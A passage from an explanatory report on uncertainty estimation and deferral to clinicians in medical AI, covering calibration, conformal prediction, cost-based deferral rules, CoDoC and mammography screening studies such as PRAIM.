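The guarantee applies to the average across all patients, not to each individual, and the rate at which sets include the correct diagnosis can be much lower within a group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common disease and 100 have a rare one. If the sets include the correct diagnosis for 882 of the first group and 68 of the second, the overall rate is exactly 95%, but nearly a third of the patients with the rare disease have a set that omits it. A doctor usually can't know which groups have a low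 rate.

A hospital can use the size of the set to decide which cases to send to a doctor. If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, only the first passes the 0.12 cut-off, and the hospital accepts the model's answer. If the probabilities are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, the set contains two diagnoses, and the case goes to a doctor with both as a shortlist.

This rule does not limit errors to 5% of the cases the model decides itself. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a set with one diagnosis and 400 get a larger set. The guarantee allows about 50 sets to omit the correct diagnosis, and all 50 could be among the 600, giving those patients an error rate of 8.3%. A hospital that wants to limit errors in the model's own decisions has to measure the error rate on those cases separately.

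### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The softmax divides all the probability among the classes the model was trained on. A skin-lesion model with no class for a certain rash therefore still classifies it as a mole, a melanoma or a wart, possibly with a confidence of 0.98. An out-of-distribution detector checks whether the image resembles the training data.

One common detector design uses the network's features, the numbers its inner layers compute from an image. After training, engineers record the features of the training images and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class. The system uses these distributions to estimate how densely the training images cluster around a new image's features. If the density is very low, the system defers to a human, whatever the softmax confidence. The cut-off could be the density that 99% of ordinary images exceed, which would send about 1% of them to a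 human unnecessarily.

The design works only if the network represents different images with different features. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because a network can discard any detail that doesn't help it tell its classes apart. Engineers therefore constrain the network during training so that very different images get very different features. They can also train the model on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but how well this works depends on how closely those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs it receives in use.

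Gillis and Trappenberg rate feature-density detectors about as highly as full ensembles for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Much of the evidence comes from easy tests, such as distinguishing photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers. An image from a new make of mammography machine differs far less obviously from the training data.

These detectors help catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They are less useful when the model misses a small cancer on an otherwise ordinary mammogram, because the image looks familiar. They also flag unusual images that the model would have read correctly. A system can combine the two signals by deferring to a human when confidence is low or the input is unfamiliar.

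### Medical language models that state their confidence

Language models, including those that also take images, write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their softmax gives the probability of the next token, not the probability that a diagnosis is right. According to research that Mattei and Loureiro cite, language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make their calibration worse.

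The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) had two small vision-language models, MedGemma and Qwen2-VL, answer multiple-choice questions about medical images and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. At first the ratings were almost useless. On OmniMedVQA, the easiest of three question sets, Qwen2-VL's average confidence was 98% when it was right and 95% when it was wrong.

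The researchers then trained the models to give better confidence ratings. They took 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA and made four versions of each by combining either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. Each model answered every version ten times, and its share of correct answers became the target for its confidence. If it got seven out of ten right with the real image and three out of ten with the black one, its confidence should be 40 percentage points lower with the black image. The training also kept the model's answers close to those it gave before.

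The table shows the results on questions outside the training data. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Model and question set | ECE before | ECE after | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
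| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.567 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.517 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.487 |

After training, MedGemma's confidence scores on OmniMedVQA were much better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct, but their calibration got worse. The model was underconfident, with an average confidence of about 64% and an accuracy of 80.5%. This tradeoff was good for deferral, because percentages are easier to correct than a ranking.

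With a threshold of 3 on the ten-point scale, the trained MedGemma flagged 10.6% of the OmniMedVQA questions for review and caught 49.8% of its errors. For every 1,000 questions, a reviewer would see 106 answers, 97 of them wrong, and about 98 other wrong answers would go unreviewed. The original model flagged 0.1% of questions and caught almost none of its errors. SteerConf, which needs no training but runs each question five times under different instructions, caught 9.9% of the errors.

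On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, training improved calibration but not ranking. The trained MedGemma offered far fewer answers, and at a threshold of 6 its wrong recommendations fell from 76 to 25 per 100 patients. But its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, so withholding the same number of answers at random would have worked about as well. Uniformly low confidence can help a hospital decide not to use a model for a certain kind of question, but it doesn't help a doctor choose which answers to check.

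*OmniMed-Jev* computes confidence from the model's scores for each possible answer instead of asking the model to state a number. The model reads an image together with the list of answers and applies a softmax to its scores, so its probabilities refer to diagnoses instead of tokens. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 for classifying images and 0.01 for identifying findings on chest X-rays, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for a text-writing model built on the same base. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because it received more detailed training and the researchers had to reconstruct the text-writing model's confidence from its token probabilities. The classification test had only 200 images.

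An ensemble can also consist of prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to predict which drugs doctors in Uganda would prescribe to children with epilepsy. The system compared its suggestions for 50 patients with the doctors' prescriptions and revised its prompts over 15 rounds. The researchers kept the five versions that did best on 20 other patients. For each new visit, the five versions suggest drug combinations, and a combination's confidence is its weighted share of the suggestions.

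The researchers then tested the system on a second group of patients, whose records were not used in training. Its first choice matched the doctor's prescription at 75% of all visits, 95% of the half where it was most confident and 99% of the quarter where it was most confident. Deferring the less confident half would therefore catch about 90% of the mismatches. That is a larger share than MedGemma's threshold caught, but specialists would have to review about five times as many cases. The researchers chose these cut-offs after seeing the results, whereas a clinic would have to set them in advance. A match also shows only that the system agreed with the doctor, who may not have chosen the best drug.

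### What each method costs to run

A hospital can spend seconds or even minutes on a scan, but a car has to process new images many times a second. The table, which draws mainly on Gillis and Trappenberg, compares the methods by the work they need before use and for each new input.

| Method | Work before use | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Fit one number on a calibration set | One run of the network |
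| Conformal prediction | Score and sort a calibration set | One run, plus a comparison with the cut-off |
| Feature-density detector | Train one network under a constraint and fit the densities | One run, plus a density calculation |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Train one network with dropout | One run for each repetition |
| Ensemble of five | Train five networks | Five runs |
| Trained stated confidence | Fine-tune a language model | One run of the language model |

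Suppose a car's camera takes 20 images a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each, and one run of the network takes 20 milliseconds. An ensemble of five networks would need 100 milliseconds on a single processor, so it would fall behind the camera unless the car ran the networks in parallel on more processors. Twenty dropout runs in a row would take 400 milliseconds, enough time for a car at 95 km/h to travel more than 10 metres.

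An ensemble needs less computation if its members share most of one network and differ only in the last layer. But sharing so much limits how much their predictions can differ. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one popular design, BatchEnsemble, whose members were nearly identical and poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

For a car, temperature scaling combined with a feature-density detector looks like the better choice, because together they need only one run of the network. But the detector's reliability depends heavily on the network's design and training, so engineers would have to retest it whenever they changed either.

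## Deciding when to defer

Whether a model should defer a case depends on how confident it is, but also on how harmful a mistake would be, how burdensome a referral would be and how often the human gets such cases right.

### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

Chow (1957) studied this problem for machines that read printed characters, and sought the best rule given separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the simplest version to Chow's later work. In that version, an error has a penalty of 1 and every rejection has a fixed penalty c, so the machine should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine needs 90% confidence.

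A fixed price makes sense if whoever receives the rejected case always gets it right, or is wrong equally often on every case. Clinicians and drivers are better at some cases than others, so their accuracy has to enter the rule. Let p be the chance that the model is right, h the chance that the human is right, E the cost of an error and r the cost of a referral, such as a radiologist's time. The average costs are:

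- acting: E × (1 − p)
- deferring: r + E × (1 − h)

Acting costs no more than deferring when E(1 − p) ≤ r + E(1 − h). Dividing by E and rearranging gives

p ≥ h − r/E.

Suppose an error has a loss of 100, a referral has a loss of 2, and radiologists are right 95% of the time. The threshold for acting is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. Deferring has an expected loss of 2 + 5 = 7 on any scan. If the model has a 96% chance of being right, acting has an expected loss of 4, so the model should act. If the chance is 90%, acting has an expected loss of 10, so the model should defer.

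The threshold falls as the cost of a referral rises, from 0.75 at a cost of 20 to 0.45 at a cost of 50. With a threshold of 0.45, a model that answers yes-or-no questions should never defer, because its confidence in the answer it gives is never below 0.5. In a car, h is the chance that the driver handles the situation in the time left, so a shorter warning lowers h and therefore the threshold.

### When the rule has the wrong numbers

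An overconfident model keeps scans that it should hand over. Suppose the model reports 0.96 confidence on a group of scans but is right on only 90% of them. The scans stay with the model because 0.96 is above the cost rule's threshold of 0.93. The hospital expects to save 3 per scan by not deferring, but it loses 3 because acting on the model's answer costs 10 on average and deferring costs 7.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A model that is overconfident only when it answers "normal" would then need a higher score for that answer than for "cancer". Fisch and colleagues instead train a second network to withhold cases on which the first network's confidence is unreliable, even if that confidence is high. In some of their tests, this cut the calibration error on the remaining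 cases by 18 to 25% compared with withholding the least confident cases.

A wrong value for h can do more damage. Suppose the hospital recalibrates the model, which now correctly reports 0.90 on the same scans, so the rule defers them. But radiologists read the unusual type of tumour in these scans correctly only 70% of the time. Deferring them costs 2 + 30 = 32 on average, against 10 for acting. The right threshold for these scans is 0.68, but the hospital used 0.93 because it relied on the radiologists' average accuracy. Fixing the model's calibration made the result worse, because the inflated score had prevented the rule from deferring scans that the model reads more accurately than the radiologists.

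### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

In screening, a missed cancer costs far more than a needless recall, so a single error cost is not enough. Suppose a miss costs 1,000, a needless recall costs 10 and a radiologist's reading costs 1. The radiologist misses 20% of cancers and recalls 10% of healthy women. If q is the probability that a woman has cancer, the average costs are:

| Action | Average cost | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 5% |
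|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model clears her | 1,000q | 1.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Model recalls her | 10(1 − q) | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Radiologist decides | 2 + 199q | 2.2 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

Clearing a woman has the lowest expected loss when her probability of cancer, q, is below about 0.25%, and recalling her has the lowest expected loss when q is above about 3.8%. Between those values, a radiologist should decide. A woman with a 1% chance of cancer therefore goes to a radiologist and a woman with a 5% chance goes straight to further tests, even though the model's confidence that they are healthy is 99% and 95% respectively. No single cut-off on confidence can produce this pattern, so the rule needs two cut-offs on the probability of cancer.

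The cut-offs depend on value judgements about harm. If the hospital rates the harm of a miss at 500 instead of 1,000, the radiologist's range becomes 0.5% to 7.3%. The example also assumes that the radiologist is equally good at every score and on every kind of tumour, which is unlikely.

### Learning where the human is better

Learning to defer drops that assumption and uses past decisions to estimate where the human does well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a melanoma that has no pigment. If a model often gets these cases wrong but the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its doubt. If the doctor knows a disease well, the model should defer more often than its own confidence would suggest. Madras and his co-authors prove that a fixed penalty for rejection is the special case in which the human's expected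 loss is the same on every example.

They tested the method on health insurance records and on data about whether criminal defendants reoffended. They had no suitable records of human decisions, so they simulated the decision-maker with a second model that received extra information. In one experiment, they reversed 30% of the decision-maker's answers for one subgroup (men in the health data and younger people in the defendants' data). The system learned to send the decision-maker fewer cases from that subgroup and more from the other. On the defendants' data, the best combinations were more accurate than either the decision-maker or a model working alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model.

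Deferral can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested a model that flags hateful or offensive tweets, together with a simulated expert that was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The model's false positive rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English, and the expert's was 3 points higher. When a simple rule sent each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap grew to 45 points. A hospital would therefore need to check the combined system on each patient group, because separate results for the model and the clinicians don't predict how fair the combination will be.

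### Training the model and the rule together

The simplest way to learn a deferral rule is to train one network to classify cases and another to predict when the human will be right. The system then uses the classifier's answer or the human's, whichever it estimates is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes some of the model's capacity. If radiologists already handle one group of patients perfectly, a small model does better by concentrating on the other patients than by trying to learn both groups. But it can do this only if its training takes the radiologists' strengths into account.

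Their method treats "defer" as an extra class. A skin-lesion network with outputs for mole, melanoma and wart gets a fourth output, and the softmax gives each of the four a share. The training loss for each past case is

−log(share of the correct class) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

Training always raises the score for the correct class, and it also raises the score for "defer" when the human was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, this produces the rule that minimises errors, which defers when the human's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. This version leaves out the referral cost, but they note it is easy to add.

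One test used photographs in ten classes, with human answers drawn from real people's labels, which were right 95.2% of the time. Training two separate networks gave a combined accuracy of 95.1%, no better than the people alone, while joint training gave 96.3%. However, the jointly trained system deferred 48% of the photographs, compared with 21% for the separate networks. The better accuracy is worth the extra deferrals only if each one is less than about 4.3% as bad as an error.

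Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found a flaw in the extra-class method. After ideal training, the share of probability given to "defer" equals h / (1 + h), where h is the human's chance of being right. To estimate h, one therefore divides that share by 1 minus the share. The share should be 0.5 for a perfect human, but the softmax allows higher values. A share of 0.6, for example, would mean that the human was right 150% of the time. In a test with a simulated expert, 39.4% of the images gave estimates above 100%.

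The solution gives every class and the "defer" option its own yes-or-no output, so the "defer" output estimates h directly and always lies between 0 and 1. This reduced the expected calibration error of h from 7.6% (with impossible values capped at 100%) to 3.0%. It also estimated a simulated expert's errors on skin lesions much more closely, and the system's overall accuracy stayed the same or improved. This is an improvement for a hospital that uses the cost rule, because the threshold depends directly on h.

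### Several experts and hidden information

A hospital may have several specialists to choose from. The natural way to extend the extra-class method is to add a separate "defer" output for each specialist, but *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) shows that this distorts training. If six of eight experts are right about a case, the case gets seven times its ordinary training weight. The model then concentrates more on easy cases, where most experts agree, and less on those where the choice between model and expert matters.

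Other researchers' corrections have created new problems. One method from 2026 rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert. This lowers the other correct experts' scores, so a specialist in a rare disease may never receive any cases. A 2025 method rewards the correct experts as a group, so its training doesn't favor the better ones. Montreuil's team instead use a softmax for the classes and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert. In their comparison, only this method stayed stable as the number of experts grew and outperformed the model alone on every real dataset, none of which was medical.

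Better training cannot make up for missing information. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a certain kind of mammogram. A radiologist is right on 95% if she has the patient's earlier images and on 60% if she doesn't, and half of the patients have earlier images. She averages 77.5%, so a system that has no data on which patients have earlier images will keep every case and get 20% wrong. With that data, it would defer only the cases with earlier images, and the error rate would fall to 12.5%.

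*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of loss is generally unavoidable when the human uses information that the deferral system cannot see. In the mammogram example, the hospital could easily record whether earlier images exist and add that to the system's inputs, but a doctor's impression of a patient is much harder to record. The paper also notes that the more finely a human's skill varies from case to case, the more the system has to know about it, and that a system that could predict the human's performance perfectly might no longer need the human.

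### CoDoC step by step

Many of these methods require retraining the diagnostic model, which a hospital usually cannot do with a commercial product. CoDoC, the system that Dvijotham and Cemgil describe, leaves the model unchanged and uses only its score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, set out the method, which works as follows:

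1. Collect past cases with the model's score, the clinician's decision and a confirmed result, such as a biopsy.
2. Divide them into four groups: diseased patients whom the clinician flagged, diseased patients whom the clinician missed, healthy people whom the clinician flagged and healthy people whom the clinician cleared.
3. Estimate how common each score is in each group. To smooth out chance gaps, replace every case with a small hump centred on its score and add up the humps.
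4. Choose how much weight to give sensitivity and how much to give specificity.
5. For every score, calculate how the weighted total would change if the clinician's answer replaced the model's. Defer at the scores where it would rise.

Suppose a band of scores just below the operating point, where the model's answer is "normal", contains 4% of all the cancers and 2% of all the healthy women. Clinicians flagged three-quarters of those cancers and a tenth of those healthy women. Deferring the band would raise sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.2, so CoDoC would defer it if the two measures were weighted equally. Suppose also that the lowest band contains 1% of the cancers and 80% of the healthy women, and that clinicians flagged half of those cancers and 4% of those healthy women. Deferring this band would raise sensitivity by 0.5 points but lower specificity by 3.2,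 so with the same weights CoDoC would accept the model's answer.

The smoothing matters most when data are scarce. Leibig's team searched directly for the pair of cut-offs that worked best on past cases, but with few cases many pairs perform equally well, and some fail on new patients. With large datasets the two approaches gave nearly identical results. CoDoC did better on a small American dataset, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so a single missed cancer changed the sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

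### CoDoC's results in mammography and tuberculosis

The main mammography test used records from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred a case, the simulation used the original result of double reading with arbitration. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone at the same false-negative rate, and 66% less work for clinicians. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7, and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The specificities they list, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a slightly smaller drop in false positives, about a fifth.

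CoDoC cannot distinguish between two women with the same score, even if radiologists would do much better on one of them. It can still pick up some differences between groups indirectly. Although it never received the women's ages, it deferred more often for those over 70, for whom the model gave more false alarms than the human reader. This recovered much of the lost specificity for these women, but the reader alone still did better.

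The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half for fitting CoDoC and half for testing it. A laboratory test of each person's sputum provided the correct diagnosis. The researchers combined radiologists' readings with each of five commercial AI systems. On their own, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

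| AI system | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | Specificity alone | Specificity with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

For the first three systems, CoDoC cut false positives by 5 to 15% with almost no loss of sensitivity, and needed a radiologist for between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. For systems 4 and 5, it raised specificity but lowered sensitivity by at least one point. Raising the operating points of those two systems could have had a similar effect, so the researchers did not count this as an improvement.

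They then checked whether a better rule could have helped systems 4 and 5. They let the rule defer in up to ten separate bands of scores instead of one, and fitted the bands directly to the test cases, which gave the rule an unfair advantage. Even so, it did little better than the AI systems alone. No rule that used only the score could have helped these two systems much with these radiologists. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

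All five AI systems were more accurate than the radiologists, yet deferring some cases to the radiologists still improved the accuracy of three of them. Deferring can therefore help even when the human is less accurate overall, as long as the human is right more often within some range of scores. These results all come from replaying old decisions, and clinicians may read a case differently when they know a model has deferred it.

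### When the experts are busy

A hospital with a fixed number of radiologists should defer the cases where they help most, which may not be the cases where the model is least confident. Suppose a radiologist has time for one more scan. On scan A, the model has a 60% chance of being right and the radiologist has a 65% chance. On scan B, the model has an 80% chance and the radiologist has a 98% chance. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send A, but if errors on the two scans are equally harmful, sending B is better. Deferring 100 scans like B would prevent 18 errors on average, compared with 5 for 100 scans like A.

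If cases arrive continuously, every referral can also delay others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, add this delay to the cost of deferring. Their experts are always right, so h is 1 and the threshold is

1 − M/E,

where M is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the extra waiting that the referral causes. As the queue grows, M rises and the threshold falls, so the system accepts answers that it would have deferred when the experts were free.

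In the main experiments an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and each waiting case cost 0.03 per round. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. For the last case of a session, which cannot delay any later ones, these settings give the following thresholds:

| Cases already waiting | Average rounds in the queue | Cost of deferring | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
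| 2 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With five cases waiting, the system would accept an answer with only a 30% chance of being right. This is optimal given the costs and the number of experts, but few hospitals would want to act on such an answer. A hospital could set a minimum threshold and treat long queues as a reason to add staff. If experts also make more mistakes when rushed, h falls too, which lowers the threshold further. Companies that run driverless taxis have the same problem when many cars ask for remote help at once.

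The system must also estimate the model's accuracy at each confidence level, but it receives the correct answer only for cases that it defers. If early results overstate the model's accuracy at one level, the system may stop deferring those cases and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that starts with a pessimistic estimate of accuracy at every level and raises it only as expert reviews come in. As a result, the algorithm defers more cases at first and fewer later.

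The learning algorithm was tested with small language models on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. The confidence score was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed with the chosen one. On the medical questions, this score was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and another 68%. A rule that treated the score as calibrated did fairly well on the mathematics problems, but on the medical questions its extra loss compared with the best possible policy was 20 to 65 times that of the best version of the learning algorithm.

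## What deferral has achieved in medical screening

Breast screening has produced some of the largest tests of deferral in medicine. Researchers first tested their models on old exams and later ran studies in working clinics, one of which included more than 460,000 women.

Most of the software in these studies sorts exams by a risk score, which is higher when the images look more suspicious. One study added a measure of uncertainty, which estimates how reliable the risk score is. The two can lead to different decisions, as with the 67-year-old woman in Utrecht, whose exam had a low risk score but high uncertainty.

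### Two cut-offs on a risk score

Leibig and colleagues' model gives each exam a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show cancer. The team set two cut-offs, so that exams below the lower one count as normal, exams above the upper one count as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. They call the two outer groups "confident" predictions, but they measure confidence only by how far the score is from the middle range, without a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty.

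The researchers chose the cut-offs on one set of exams and then tested them on past exams from the two outside sites, 2,793 with cancer and 80,058 without. They weighted the results to match the share of cancers in the real programme.

| Who decides | Exams the model correctly clears | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| The model alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
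| Both, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, more cleared and fewer flagged | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Both, fewer cleared and more flagged | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

In the main setting, sensitivity and specificity both improved because the model classified only the exams on which it was more accurate than the radiologists. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random exam with cancer above a random normal one, was 0.951 on all exams and 0.982 on the exams it classified. Part of that increase is expected, because deferring exams with middle scores removes those where cancers and normal images are hardest to tell apart, so the comparison with radiologists on the same exams is more informative.

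The main weakness is that the data included only cancers found by screening, so at least one of the two original readers had flagged every one of them. Double reading therefore has a sensitivity of 100% by this measure. The extra 2.6 percentage points come from cancers that one radiologist missed and the other caught, and the data cannot be used to tell how the model would have handled cancers that both missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every decision the model made. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

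Other replays have given similar results. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies, including a Danish simulation of 114,421 exams by Lauritzen and colleagues. The software cleared the exams with the lowest scores and recalled the women with the highest, and two radiologists read the rest. Detection went from 6.91 to 6.81 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls fell from 2.53% to 2.06%. Across the review's triage studies, in which a risk score decides how many people read each exam, triage found about the same number of cancers as conventional reading (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07) and led to 11% fewer recalls. Nearly all of these triage studies were simulations.

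### Adding a measure of uncertainty

Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues tested the rule that would have sent the Utrecht woman's exam to radiologists. According to RSNA, Verboom added a second number alongside the probability of malignancy because neural networks tend to be overconfident, so that probability is not always a good guide to how certain the model should be.

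The team used 41,469 exams from 15,522 women screened in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. They divided the women into two equal groups, set the thresholds on the first and tested the rule on the second. They tried eight measures of uncertainty, according to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025). They chose the entropy of the model's average probability for the most suspicious region of the breast. If the entropy was low, the model's decision to clear or recall the woman stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

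The model decided 38% of the exams. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 with ordinary double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The model's AUC was 0.96 on the exams where it was certain and 0.87 on the rest, so the uncertainty measure separated exams the model reads well from those it reads less well. Cancer was about as common among the certain exams (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6), so the certain exams were not just those of healthy women.

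The model's sensitivity was still slightly lower than double reading's on the exams with certain predictions, at 85.4% against 88.9%. The one cancer found at screening that the rule would have missed was a ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond a milk duct. The first radiologist had also read that exam as normal, and the woman was recalled only because the second radiologist disagreed and arbitration supported the recall. The dataset contained 34 interval cancers, with about 17 in the test half, which is too few to tell whether the rule would miss more cancers.

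It is also unclear how much the uncertainty measure adds to a risk score. Entropy for a yes-or-no question depends only on the probability p, so a limit on it amounts to two cut-offs on p, the same kind of rule as Leibig's. A limit of 0.72, for example, accepts every p below 0.2 or above 0.8. Verboom's rule differs in that the entropy comes from one region of the image and the recall decision from the score for the whole exam, but the two numbers seem to move together. In RSNA's three examples, exams with scores of 30, 40 and 44 had uncertainties of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98. Comparing the entropy rule with two cut-offs on the ordinary score, at the same workload, would show how much the uncertainty measure adds.

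Verboom argues for building uncertainty into AI models, but does not present this rule as the best way to divide the work. In an interview with AJMC (2025), she also cautioned that the numbers may not apply in countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, such as the United States. Acceptance is another obstacle, because the model would have made 19% of the recalls with no radiologist involved, and most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggests that radiologists could check the model's recalls as well as the uncertain exams.

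### What each study design can show about missed cancers

In a replay nobody acts on the model's output. If the model flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared, she had no biopsy at the time, so researchers have to guess from later diagnoses whether she already had cancer. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster, but this jury is out* (2026) describes a review from the University of California, Los Angeles, which found that estimates of the share of interval cancers that AI could have spotted on the earlier mammogram ranged from about 5% to 78%. Hannah Milch, one of the reviewers, points out that finding a cancer in hindsight does not show that the software would have led to an earlier diagnosis. A radiologist might have dismissed the software's warning.

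Prospective studies, which follow women from the time of screening, come in three main designs. A paired trial applies two reading strategies to every woman's images, so differences between patients cannot explain the result, and researchers can count the cancers that one strategy found and the other missed. But a paired trial cannot show how many interval cancers, those that appear between screening rounds, each strategy would leave. If the radiologists find a cancer that the AI strategy missed, the woman is treated, and researchers cannot learn whether it would have appeared between rounds had the AI strategy been used alone.

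An observational study compares groups that form in ordinary practice. It can be very large and realistic, but the groups may differ in ways other than whether the AI was used. For instance, if radiologists use the AI mainly on easy exams, the AI group will contain fewer cancers whatever the software does. Researchers can correct only for differences they know about and have recorded.

A randomised trial assigns each woman to one strategy by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If researchers then follow both groups until the next round, they can attribute a difference in interval cancers to the strategy. But interval cancers are so rare, at fewer than two per 1,000 women, that a trial of 100,000 women yields fewer than 200.

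### PRAIM: radiologists keep every decision

PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, tested a later version of Vara's software between 2021 and 2023. The software again relied on risk scores with two cut-offs and had no separate measure of uncertainty, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Unlike in Leibig's simulation, radiologists still made the decision on every exam.

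The software tagged low-scoring exams, 56.7% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on untagged exams. The highest-scoring 1.5% triggered a "safety net". The radiologist first read these exams without help, and if they judged one normal, the software marked the suspicious area and showed an alert prompting a second look.

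Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. They recalled 541 women as a result and found 204 cancers, about 12% of the cancers in the AI group. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of everyone recalled in that group. The researchers conclude that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

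The "normal" tags were sometimes wrong. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women despite the tag and found 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 normal-tagged exams. Screening would have missed all 20 if nobody had read those exams. In the control group, radiologists did not see the tags and found 25 cancers among the exams that the software had classed as normal, or one for every 4,300. The lower rate in the AI group could reflect automation bias, with radiologists looking less carefully at exams tagged "normal". But the two groups of exams also differed, because radiologists chose when to use the tool.

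That choice is the study's biggest problem. Some radiologists worked through the normal-tagged exams in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the AI viewer lacked some useful features, such as zooming in on all four images at once. So the AI group received a larger share of easy exams. The researchers had to replace their original analysis with one that gave more weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on the radiologists involved and the software's tag.

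| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The headline result, a detection rate 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), comes from the corrected figures. The correction more than doubled the raw difference in detection and turned an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. One of several checks on the correction was a comparison in which the AI should have had no effect, and there the corrected difference was only 0.8%. The gain is plausible, but it depends much more on a statistical model than a randomised result would.

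More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Some of these would have become invasive, but others would never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Follow-up could be as short as 200 days, so PRAIM has not yet shown whether the software reduces interval cancers.

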